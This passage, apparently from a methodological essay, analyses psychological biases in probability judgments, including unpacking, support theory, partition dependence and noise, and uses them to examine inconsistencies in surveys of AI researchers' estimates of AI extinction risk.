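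Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found a similar effect among 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. On average, the first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second group gave a total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which cover the same possibilities. An unpacking effect can therefore appear even when people see all the parts in one list.

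The effect was larger when each person judged only one possibility. Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and asked each of them for the probability of one outcome:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
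| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Sum | 164% |

The French dialysis figures could legitimately add up to 160% because each was a stand-alone probability. The Tel Aviv physicians' mean estimates should have added up to 100% if the physicians answered coherently and the groups held similar views, because the man can die only once and the four periods cover every possible date. Chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the excess, since the 95% confidence interval for the sum ran from 134% to 194%. Judgments like these are *subadditive*, which means that the judged total (here 100%, because some outcome is certain) is smaller than the sum of the judgments of its mutually exclusive parts.

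The excess over 100% disappears when there are only two possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues asked half of a group of 149 medical students for the probability that a patient would survive his stay in hospital, and the other half for the probability that the same patient would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. This suggests that people don't simply overestimate whatever a question asks about.

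Another possible explanation is that respondents take the question as a hint that the outcome is a serious prospect. But the Tel Aviv physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. Redelmeier and colleagues also point to experiments in which the unpacking effect appeared even though people knew that the possibility they were judging had been picked at random.

Unpacking also affects the judgments of specialists in world politics. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign-policy experts how else the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 might have ended. Experts who thought through particular ways it could have turned violent gave violence a higher probability than they otherwise would have, and some assigned too much probability to too many scenarios. Those who preferred tidy explanations of history were more inclined to dismiss alternative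 endings altogether. Unpacking can therefore help a person consider outcomes they had overlooked and also lead them to overestimate how likely those outcomes were.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some *support*, s(A), which represents the strength of the evidence a person can bring to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than its alternative B is

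P(A,B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Now let A be a general description, such as "AI wipes out humanity", and let A₁ and A₂ be mutually exclusive routes that together make up A. The theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Thinking about each route produces at least as much support as thinking about the general event. People may remember a route they had forgotten, or take one more seriously because they see it named in the question. Forgetting can't fully explain the effect. In 1997 Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky reported that people gave a lower probability to "homicide" than to "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", although almost everyone already knows that a killer is one or the other.

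Suppose a respondent has support of 10 for "AI wipes out humanity" and 90 for "AI does not wipe out humanity". The stated total is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. When misuse, war and loss of control are named as routes, the respondent has support of 4, 4 and 6 for them, or 14 altogether. If a single question lists all three, the answer is 14 ÷ 104, or 13.5%.

Asking about each route separately can raise the sum further. When the respondent judges misuse, the alternative is "no extinction through misuse", which includes extinction through war or loss of control. If the respondent doesn't think of those two, support for the alternative stays at 90. The three answers are then 4/94, 4/94 and 6/96, which add up to 14.8%.

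The formula also explains why the medical students' figures added up to 99%. If A and B are the only possibilities, their judged probabilities are s(A) and s(B) divided by the same sum, so they must add up to 100%. Unpacking the *alternative* lowers the judged probability instead. If a survey listed several ways humanity might survive the development of AI, and this raised support for survival from 90 to 110, the 10% would fall to 8.3%.

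In Tversky and Koehler's experiments, the sum of the parts exceeded the whole by more when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. The gap also grew when people received evidence consistent with the possibilities they were judging. For instance, an incident in which an AI agent broke into a government computer might make misuse, war and loss of control all seem more likely. Someone who read about it and then judged each route separately could raise all three estimates without noticing that their sum had grown by more than the total probability they stated.

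### Lists that lower a probability

Listing cases of an event can lower its judged probability, which support theory implies should never happen. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues compared general descriptions, such as death from disease, with versions that named a few cases and ended with "or any other disease". Naming typical cases made no difference, but naming untypical ones lowered people's estimates. Such judgments are *superadditive*, with a total larger than the sum of the parts. The researchers' explanation was that people already think of typical cases when they read the general description, so listing them adds nothing. A list of rarer diseases draws attention away from heart disease and cancer, even though "any other disease" includes them.

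Adding an unlikely alternative can also lower people's probability estimates, even though "A or B" cannot be less likely than A. Carlson and Yates (1989) found in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* that people very commonly judge "A or B" less likely than one of its parts. Participants seemed to be averaging the two probabilities, and had not misread "or" as "one or the other but not both". Someone who averages 8% for loss of control and 2% for misuse would give 5% to "loss of control or misuse", when the answer must be at least 8%.

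### The pull towards equal shares

When people divide 100% among several options, their answers can't total more than 100%, but the list of options can still affect how they divide it. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued in 2005 that people start by giving every option an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. The probability they give an event therefore depends on how the questioner has divided up the possibilities, which Fox and Clemen called *partition dependence*.

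A simple way to write this is to give the equal share a weight w:

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1 / number of options).

Suppose someone thinks that, if an AI catastrophe happens, the chance is 70% that loss of control is the cause, 20% that misuse is and 10% that war is. With w = 30%, their answers are 59%, 24% and 17%. If the survey splits loss of control into three options, making five in total, those three get 67% between them, misuse gets 20% and war gets 13%. Loss of control gains eight points because it takes up more of the list, even though the respondent's beliefs haven't changed.

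The Stanford doctors' answers partly fit this account. The short list had three options and the long list six, so equal shares would be 33% and 17%. Gastroenteritis got close to those shares, at 31% and 16%. Ectopic pregnancy, by subtraction, got about 19% on the short list and 15% on the long one, a much smaller fall than equal shares would produce, so the doctors were also using their medical knowledge.

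### Random error

Costello and Watts argue that people do reason by the rules of probability, but with random errors along the way. Imagine that a person estimates the chance of rain by recalling past days and counting the wet ones. Each time, there is a small probability d of misreading the day, so that a wet day counts as dry or a dry day as wet. If the true proportion of wet days is P, the count will on average include a share 1 − d of the wet days and a share d of the dry ones:

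average answer = P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d.

Costello and Watts use memory only as an example of a source of noise, and they expect other sources to cause similar biases. Someone judging AI risk has no past human extinctions to recall, but might imagine many possible futures and misclassify a few of them.

Random errors raise estimates of low probabilities and lower estimates of high ones. When an event is rare, there are many more chances to count a non-event by mistake than to miss a real event. Estimates are correct on average only when the true probability is 50%.

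If five mutually exclusive routes each have a true probability of 2%, and d is 2%, the average answer for each route is 0.96 × 2% + 2%, or 3.92%, and the five add up to 19.6%. ("True" here means what the person would answer without noise, which could itself be far from the facts.) The average stated total is 0.96 × 10% + 2%, or 11.6%. Without noise, both would be 10%. The eight-point gap arises because the sum includes the extra d five times, while the stated total includes it once. For n exclusive routes, the gap is always (n − 1)d, here 4 × 2%. Asking more people makes the averages more precise but does not change the gap.

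Noise can reverse the order of two nested events in one person's answers, especially if their probabilities are close, but it cannot reverse the average answers if both questions are equally noisy. This is because the formula gives the more probable event a higher average as long as d is below 50%. For the same reason, a person should put the special case above the general one at most half the time. Costello and Watts admit that equal noise is "somewhat unrealistic", and neither limit holds without it. Suppose an AI war has a true probability of 2% and a d of 5%, and extinction from any cause has a true probability of 4% and a d of 2%. The average answers are then 6.8% for the war and 5.8% for extinction from any cause.

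At low probabilities, even a tiny difference in noise is enough to reverse two estimates. If the Istanbul figures of 0.14% and 0.47% were ordinary averages, a d about a third of a percentage point higher for the question about Poland could account for the reversal. A question about two events might well be that much harder to answer consistently. But the 85% who chose the feminist bank teller exceed the limit of one half, so Costello and Watts attribute that result partly to the confusing features of the Linda problem.

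Costello and Watts's best evidence comes from a combination of answers in which noise should cancel. For any two events A and B, the probability of A plus the probability of B must equal the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A or B". Each side has two answers, so both contain the same amount of noise. In the experiment on Irish weather, where about half the individual comparisons broke the rules of probability, the two sides differed by an average of only 0.66 points on a 100-point scale. The fit was worse in a second experiment with 66 people, where the same combination was off by 3.9 points in one direction and another combination was off by 3.8 points in the other. Costello and Watts report an average of −0.01 for the two together, which makes the fit look better than it was.

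They also found that people with noisier answers committed the conjunction fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57. But part of this correlation comes from how they measured noise. They calculated it from the same answers they used to count fallacies, so an unusually high answer for "A and B" raises both the noise estimate and the number of fallacies.

Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, accept that the conjunction fallacy is real but cite newer experiments against the view that noise explains it. They add that judgments are still biased if noise pushes them in a predictable direction. Tversky and Kahneman had already rejected the idea that people hold a coherent set of beliefs with errors on top, and suspected that "incoherence is more than skin deep".

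The Tel Aviv results are also hard to explain with a model with equal noise. For n exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility, noise should make the average answers add up to 100% + (n − 2)d. With two outcomes the sum is 100%, as it nearly was for the medical students. With four outcomes, a sum of 164% requires a d of 32%. But the model gives even an impossible event an average of d, so no average answer could be below 32%, and the physicians gave 14% to death in hospital. Only about 13 physicians judged each outcome, so this is not conclusive, but explaining such a large excess probably requires something like unpacking as well as noise.

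### What the explanations predict for AI risk

If people judge scenarios by how coherent the story is, their average probability estimate for extinction through a named route could be higher than for extinction from AI in general. The difference should be largest when different people answer the two questions and the named route is plausible but not obvious. Specialists who think about these routes every day should be less affected than other AI researchers, just as the forecasters needed less reminding about oil prices than about Poland. Putting both questions on the same page, or asking in how many of 100 possible futures each event happens, should reduce the error but not eliminate it.

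Support theory predicts that when people judge mutually exclusive routes separately, the probabilities will add up to more than the stated total, and that the excess will usually grow as a survey divides the routes more finely. It also predicts that the stated total will rise if the question lists familiar routes. Sloman's results suggest that listing familiar routes would leave the total unchanged, and that listing only far-fetched ones would lower it. Two surveys that both give examples could therefore move the total in opposite directions.

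Partition dependence matters most when respondents assume that a catastrophe has happened and divide 100% among possible causes. With five options, answers near 20% may partly reflect the number of options. Researchers can test for this by splitting one option in two for some respondents and checking whether the two parts together get a larger share than the single option does.

For a single yes-or-no question, the noise model makes almost the same prediction as partition dependence. With two options, the equal share is 50%, and a pull of weight w = 2d towards 50% gives exactly Costello and Watts's formula. Both accounts imply that answers about very unlikely events will be too high. This could matter a lot for extinction, where many people's beliefs may be close to zero. If d is 2%, a person who believes a route has a 0.1% chance will give an average answer of about 2.1%, more than twenty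 times that belief, while someone who believes 30% will give an average answer of 30.8%.

Noise and support theory differ over which routes cause the excess. If all the questions are equally noisy, the sum for five routes should exceed the total by 4d whether the routes are dull or vivid. Support theory allows a larger excess for routes that easily bring evidence to mind. A survey could separate the two explanations by including control questions about events with known, tiny probabilities. If people give 2% to those as well, much of the probability they give to an unlikely AI route may be noise.

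## Surveys of AI researchers

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, people who publish AI research estimate how soon machines will gain various abilities and how this will affect humanity. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team gave differently worded questions to randomly chosen groups of respondents, so readers can check whether researchers give a narrow danger a lower probability than the broader danger that includes it.

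In October 2023 the team wrote to people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey covered only two of the conferences and had 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results as a preprint. A journal version with the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) added some figures and corrections. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, lists the 2024 results as still to come.

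The response rate was 15%, and the people who took part may be more worried about AI than those who didn't. The team tried to prevent this by offering $50 and keeping the invitation vague about the topic. Any such bias would affect the overall level of the estimates, but it matters much less when comparing two wordings, because the groups who saw them were random samples of the same respondents.

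### Three versions of the extinction question

All three versions of the question concerned the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, half the respondents estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause it, and a quarter estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would. The remaining quarter answered the first version with "within the next 100 years" added. The 2022 survey had only the first two versions.

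| Version | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 |
| AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 |

The first version of the question covers the total probability, and the second covers only one route, loss of control. Human extinction caused by AI systems that humans cannot control is also human extinction caused by advances in AI, so the route cannot be more probable than the total. But the median and mean estimates were both higher for the route in both years.

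The question with a deadline is also a special case of the first, so its estimates should be no higher. Unlike the question that named a cause, which drew higher estimates, it had the same median as the first and a mean 1.8 points lower. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues add that 41% of the people given the deadline answered 10% or more, compared with 47% of those without it.

No respondent contradicted themselves here, because each saw only one version, and random groups can differ by chance.

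### Whether chance could explain the reversal

Grace and her colleagues did not report a test of this difference. The following calculation is not theirs, but it uses the means, standard deviations and numbers of answers in their preprint. The standard error of the gap between two group means is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s is each group's standard deviation and n its number of answers. For 2023 this is √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661), or about 1.2 points. The gap of 3.2 points is 2.7 times as large. If the two wordings made no difference on average, chance would produce a gap this big, in one direction or the other, less than one time in a hundred.

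The 2022 figures are weaker evidence. The gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but there were so few answers that the standard error was about 2.7 points, which makes the gap 1.75 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. Combining the two years, with more weight on the larger survey, gives a gap of about 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1. This treats the two samples as independent, although a few people may have answered in both years.

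The reversal is therefore probably real, but it is small compared with the disagreement among researchers, whose answers have a standard deviation of more than 20 percentage points. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the three versions as "mostly consistent". That description is fair for judging whether AI researchers think the risk is closer to 10% or to one in a million, but it is less helpful for adding up routes, because a few points matter when the total is 16%.

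### Why the median doubled

In 2023, the median answer was 5% among those asked about AI advances and 10% among those asked about loss of control, while the means were 16.2% and 19.4%. The difference between the medians looks much bigger because people like round numbers. In the AI advances group, 47% answered 10% or more, so the median fell to the next popular number, 5%. In the loss of control group, 51% answered 10% or more, which put the median at 10%. Chance alone would produce a gap of about four percentage points between these shares nearly one time in ten.

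Clustering at round numbers cannot explain the gap between the means, since both groups presumably round in the same way. The gap comes partly from pessimists, who gave noticeably higher numbers when the question named loss of control. In both years the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points for AI advances and 29 points for loss of control. The lower quartile for AI advances must lie between zero and the median of 5%, so the upper quartile was between 19% and 24%. The upper quartile for loss of control was at least 29%.

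### Why naming a cause raised the answers

One explanation is the conjunction fallacy. "Future AI advances" is vague, while losing control of advanced AI systems begins a story many researchers know. When the 2022 results came out, the organisers suggested that respondents might be judging the scenario by how representative it seemed. The deadline also fits this explanation, because "within the next 100 years" makes the event more specific without making it easier to imagine.

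The increase is much smaller than the one Tversky and Kahneman found when they added an invasion of Poland to a question about a diplomatic break. Their forecasters' geometric mean more than tripled, while naming loss of control raised the AI researchers' arithmetic mean by a fifth, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. A smaller effect makes sense because loss of control is probably the first thing many AI researchers think of when a survey mentions extinction, whereas few people thought of Poland without a reminder.

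Another possibility is that some respondents read the question as conditional. A question about the chance of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction can be read as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans were unable to control AI, and that probability can correctly be higher than the total. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that humans lose control of AI, and a 40% chance of this causing extinction if it happens. The probability of both is 12%, but a researcher who reads the question conditionally will answer 40%. If everyone held these beliefs and one person in ten read the question that way, the mean answer would be 14.8%, nearly three points higher, so a small minority of misreadings could produce the whole gap.

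A conditional reading would also explain why the gap is so large among the high answers. But it is hard to distinguish from the conjunction fallacy, because Tversky and Kahneman thought people often commit the fallacy by judging the conditional probability instead of the joint one. In practice, the two explanations differ in whether clearer wording would remove the effect. A survey could ask some people for the probability "that humans will lose control of advanced AI systems and that this will then cause human extinction". If their mean fell below the mean for the question about AI advances, ambiguity would be the more likely explanation.

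A few respondents might also deny that the events are nested. Someone who blames extinction on the humans who failed to control AI, rather than on the advances in AI, could treat the two versions as describing separate events. This reading seems strained, since nobody can lose control of an advanced AI system unless someone has built it, but the word "causing" allows it.

Random error could also make the mean for loss of control higher than the mean for the total, but only if people found the question about control harder. In Costello and Watts's model, if everyone believed that the total was 10% and that loss of control was the only route, equal error rates on the two questions would produce equal means. To produce the means of 16.2% for the total and 19.4% for loss of control, the error rates would have to be about 8% and 12%, respectively.

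The published figures are not enough to determine which of these explanations is right. The conjunction fallacy and the conditional reading both seem more plausible than the others, and both may contribute. Under either explanation, 19.4% is a poor estimate of the probability AI researchers would give for loss of control after comparing their answer with the total.

### The question with five outcomes

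All respondents also received an earlier question about the long-run effect of AI. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and the example given for "extremely bad" was human extinction. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives the 2023 results, and *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) gives the 2022 means.

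| Outcome | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| Sum | 75% | 100% | 99% |

The medians sum to only 75%, although every respondent's answers had to add up to 100%. Medians can therefore fail to add up even when no one has made a mistake. The means do add up to 100%, except for one percentage point lost to rounding in 2022.

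The mismatch is between this question and the direct one about AI advances. "Extremely bad" seems to cover extinction, permanent disempowerment and perhaps other disasters, such as a lasting global dictatorship, so it should get at least as much probability as extinction and disempowerment alone. But in 2023 its mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the direct question. Both medians were 5%, so the difference comes from the higher answers. Only one respondent in ten gave "extremely bad" 25% or more, and 38% gave it 10% or more, compared with 47% for the direct question. With this many answers, the gap cannot be due to chance.

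Grace's team added the direct questions in 2022 to find out what people meant by "extremely bad". Because the medians were similar, Grace guessed that much of the probability in that category was for disasters on the scale of extinction. The 2023 means make this harder to infer. If people give different probabilities to roughly the same disaster when asked in two formats, similar medians can't show what they had in mind.

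### How both answers could be right

The question with five outcomes assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so it excludes futures in which weaker AI, or people using it, destroys humanity first. The direct question includes those futures, so its answer can be higher. But this difference can explain the gap only if weaker AI is very dangerous. Suppose a researcher whose answers match the two means is 90% sure that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Futures with it contribute at most 0.9 × 9%, or 8.1 points, to the total of 16.2%. The other 8.1 points must come from the remaining 10% of futures, in which AI would have to destroy or disempower humanity 81% of the time. If the researcher gives high-level machine intelligence only a 50% chance, that figure falls to 23%, still much higher than the 9% for futures with high-level machine intelligence.

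A better explanation is that some respondents don't count all disempowerment as "extremely bad". They might expect AI systems to take over every important decision but leave people comfortable, and call that "on balance bad" or even good. The direct question counts this outcome if they consider the loss of power permanent and severe. To close the gap this way, the average respondent would have to move 7.2 points from other categories, which is two-fifths of everything they put under "on balance bad". AI Impacts says it is unclear how much probability respondents gave to literal extinction, and reports that some wrote in other kinds of disaster. Still, the direct question describes the disempowerment as similarly severe to extinction, so it would be odd for respondents to put most of it under "on balance bad".

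The answer format could also create the gap, even if the questions mean the same thing. The five-outcome question lists four outcomes besides "extremely bad", and support theory predicts that people will give an event a lower probability when its alternatives are listed. Partition dependence, the tendency to shift answers towards an equal share for each option, would also produce a lower estimate with five options, where the equal share is 20%, than with a yes-or-no question, where it is 50%. If the equal share has a weight of 24% and the average underlying belief is 5.5%, the average answers would be 9% and 16.2% respectively, matching the 2023 results. On this account, both formats inflate the estimated risk, and the yes-or-no question inflates it more.

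Neither of these accounts explains the change since 2022. In 2022 the mean was 14% for "extremely bad" and 15.7% for the direct question, a gap of 1.7 points. A fixed effect of the answer format should have produced a gap of about seven points. The 2022 mean for the direct question has a standard error of only 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Between the two surveys, the mean for "extremely bad" fell by five points while the mean for the direct question rose by half a point, although both should have fallen if researchers had simply become more optimistic.

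A change in the survey could be responsible. AI Impacts notes that it altered the order and flow of the questions in 2023. Respondents now answered the question with five outcomes early on and the extinction question at the end, after other questions about AI that may have made them more worried or more alert to what could go wrong. The larger set of conferences is a less likely cause, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. It is hard to say more without knowing exactly how the 2022 questions were ordered.

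### Comparing each person's two answers

Answers to the two types of question can be compared for individual respondents, because 97% answered the question with five outcomes and 95% answered one of the three extinction questions. AI Impacts has made the anonymised answers public. Grace and colleagues do not report this comparison. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the answers about timing instead.

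The published shares set a minimum for how many people gave extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than an extremely bad outcome. The 1,321 people asked about AI advances were a random sample of the respondents, so about 38% of them should have given "extremely bad" 10% or more. But 47% gave extinction or disempowerment 10% or more. At least 9% of them, or about 120 people, must therefore have given 10% or more to extinction or disempowerment and less than 10% to an extremely bad outcome. The true number is probably larger, because this count leaves out people who gave, for example, 20% to an extremely bad outcome and 40% to extinction or disempowerment.

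Not all of these people were inconsistent, since some may have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad". A stricter check would be whether each person's direct answer was higher than the sum of their figures for the two bad outcomes. Someone who gave 5% to "extremely bad", 10% to "on balance bad" and 30% to extinction or disempowerment would have to think that half of that 30% covers outcomes that are neutral or good, or that would happen without high-level machine intelligence.

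The same data could improve the comparison between AI advances and loss of control. Everyone answered the question with five outcomes before seeing either version, so those answers can show how pessimistic each group already was. If the people asked about loss of control had also given higher answers to the earlier question, part of the 3.2-point gap would be due to chance. Adjusting for the earlier answers would also reduce the standard error. If the correlation between a person's two answers were 0.6, it would fall by a fifth, from 1.2 points to just under 1.

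### Does a narrow answer set a minimum for the total?

Critics have complained that only about a quarter of the respondents estimated the risk within 100 years. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that the other three-quarters answered very similar questions and the answers can be combined. She reasons that if the median researcher gives 5% to extinction within 100 years, the chance is "presumably at least 5% for all time". In a footnote she extends the argument to the more specific version of the question, about control. If some people put the overall risk at 5% or more, others put the risk within 100 years that high, and others put the risk from a particular cause that high, she argues, then the whole group puts the overall risk at 5% or more.

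The reasoning is valid for people with coherent beliefs, but it predicts too high a total when applied to the version about loss of control. The median answer to that version was 10%, and the respondents were a random sample, so the median researcher should put the total at 10% or more. But respondents who were asked for the total directly gave a median of 5%. If researchers give answers to narrow questions that are too high for their own totals, a narrow answer shows only that they must raise the total or lower the narrow answer to be consistent, not what total they would state.

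A more careful version of Grace's argument avoids this problem. It pools everyone's answers and counts the people whose answers to the version they saw commit them to at least a given probability. More than half are committed to at least 5%, since that was the lowest of the three medians. The shares committed to at least 10% were 47%, 51% and 41% in the three versions, which together make about 1,230 of 2,637 people, or 47%. That is just short of a majority, so the pooled argument supports a median of at least 5% but not of at least 10%.

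When asked for the total itself, 1,321 people gave a median of 5%, so the conclusion about 5% doesn't really need the argument. Grace also argues that this result holds however her team asks. The median was 5% or 10% for all three extinction questions and for "extremely bad", and in 2016 and 2022. It was 5% among respondents in both universities and industry, and among those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. It was 9% among those who had thought about them a lot, and 10% among those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates. Grace also considers the possibility that everyone who left the survey early or skipped the extinction question was among the least worried. The true medians would then lie at the current 47.5th and 45th percentiles, which are both still 5%.

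This is good evidence that the 5% does not depend on one choice of wording or on a few worried respondents. But some of its stability comes from rounding. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. About a fifth of respondents therefore gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them presumably gave exactly 5%. With so many answers at one number, the median stays at 5% unless opinions shift by several percentage points. If the median is near the edge of that cluster, however, a small change can make it jump.

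A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others, which Grace and colleagues cite, found a median of 2% for "extremely bad", rather than 5%. It had 524 participants, drawn from authors at the same two conferences that Grace used in 2016 and 2022, and asked a very similar question with five outcomes. All the versions in Grace's surveys also asked for a percentage, and a separate experiment on the general public got far lower answers by asking for odds of 1 in some number. Grace doubts that this matters much for AI researchers, because someone who believes the risk is one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%.

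"At least 5%" is therefore a reasonable summary of the median respondent's answer on total probability in 2022 and 2023. Using the 10% for loss of control as a minimum would base the total on that higher answer, even though a special case cannot be more probable than the total that includes it.

### Similar conflicts over dates

The surveys' largest mismatch concerns timing. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so the forecast for occupations should have reached 50% no later than the forecast for tasks did. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

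Part of the gap may be legitimate. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume no major disruption to science, so those asked about occupations could allow for wars and collapses. The occupations group had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and tried to name one of the last jobs to be automated. Thinking about the hardest cases probably made full automation seem further off. The preprint adds that some people may have been thinking of when employers would actually replace workers, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

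The answer format alone changed forecasts of the same event under the same assumptions, which is a framing effect. Half the respondents got three probabilities and gave a number of years for each, and the other half got three dates and gave a probability for each. The first group's forecast put a 50% chance on machines doing every task within 17 years, and the second group's within 34 years. Grace and her colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

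In the extinction answers, the mean of 14.4% for the next 100 years is eight-ninths of the 16.2% for all time, so researchers seem to expect most of the danger within a century. This fits easily with machines doing every task by about 2047, but is harder to reconcile with a forecast that gives all occupations only a 50% chance of being automatable by 2116, unless AI can destroy or disempower humanity well before it can do every job.

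The questions about dates also allow a direct check on individuals, because each person gave three estimates for the same event. The chance that machines can do something within 20 years cannot be lower than the chance within 10. Grace and colleagues found that 206 of 2,752 people, or about 7%, broke this rule at least once, and removed those answers. Some had apparently misunderstood the task, since 67 of them also gave probabilities elsewhere that added up to 100%, as if they were dividing one event among three dates. The other respondents kept their answers in order when they could see all three dates together, but no respondent could see the three extinction questions together.

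## Surveys of people who specialise in AI risk

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger asked the same people two questions about existential catastrophe, so readers can compare each person's answers. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff are unusually pessimistic about AI. He contacted about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Those he contacted belonged to MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organisations, or had recently left OpenAI. Bensinger (2021) warns in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* that people's views may have affected whether they responded. Many of them also chose this work because they think the danger is serious, so their estimates are a poor guide to what other experts believe. The estimates are more useful for checking whether people who know the subject well give consistent answers to the two questions.

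### Two causes that overlap

For both questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in the first question and misalignment, meaning AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended, in the second. The mean answers were about 30% for too little research and 40% for misalignment, and the medians were 20% and 30%.

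Too little research may look like a special case of misalignment, since the point of the research is to make AI systems behave as intended. But Bensinger asked people to compare our future with that of a world that made a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years before anyone builds human-level AI. Some respondents thought this would prevent other disasters too, and some thought misalignment could ruin the future in spite of it:

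| Too little research | Misalignment | Respondent's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | So large an effort might also fix failures of coordination, which could lead to nuclear war, for example |
| 73% | 70% | Some AI dangers other than misalignment have technical solutions |
| 26% | 66% | Developers might ignore the solution, competition might make it too costly, or there might not be one |
| 20% | 90% | Enough technical research is necessary but far from sufficient |

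Neither event implies the other, so any pair of probabilities can be coherent. Bensinger published 19 pairs with the respondents' comments. Twelve respondents gave misalignment a higher probability than too little research, five did the reverse, and two gave equal probabilities. Someone who believed that technical research could prevent only misalignment would be wrong to give too little research the higher probability, but the respondents who explained such answers did not believe this.

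The two answers limit the probability that at least one of the two causes ruins the future. For the person who answered 20% and 90%, this probability must be at least 90%. If everyone's answers are coherent, its mean across the whole group must be between 40% and 70%. Bensinger didn't ask for this probability or for the total risk from AI, so his survey has no total to check the two routes against.

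The comments also show how much the answers depend on how the question is interpreted. One respondent gave misalignment 50% but would have said about 15% on a narrower reading, which excluded futures that are disappointing only because nobody builds sufficiently advanced AI. This 35-point difference is more than three times the gap between the two means.

### A broader question with lower answers

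Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran a similar survey in August 2020 and published a summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, in June 2021. They asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, by any route, and got 75 responses. The mean was 23% and the median 10%.

Their definition covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. That includes misalignment, deliberate misuse, wars that AI makes possible and a failure to do enough safety research. A person's answer should therefore be at least as high as their answer to either of Bensinger's questions. But the mean was 23%, compared with 40% for misalignment alone in Bensinger's survey, and the median was a third of Bensinger's median for misalignment. In an online discussion of Bensinger's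 results, one of the organisers said that their own figures should have been higher than his.

Different people answered the two surveys, so the gap between them doesn't mean anyone contradicted themselves. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if the answers in both surveys had a standard deviation of 30 points, more than for any of Grace's extinction questions, the gap would be three times its standard error. But the two surveys were not random samples of the same population.

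MIRI's staff account for part of the gap. They were five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, but only one of the 43 who named an employer in the other survey. The five gave misalignment a mean probability of 80%, and without them Bensinger's mean falls to about 35%. Excluding the 17 people who named no employer as well lowers the mean to 28% and the median to 26%, which is still far above 10%, but there is no good reason to exclude them all just because a few might work at MIRI. The gap would be slightly wider without OpenAI's staff, whom only Bensinger surveyed, because they gave misalignment an average of just 21%.

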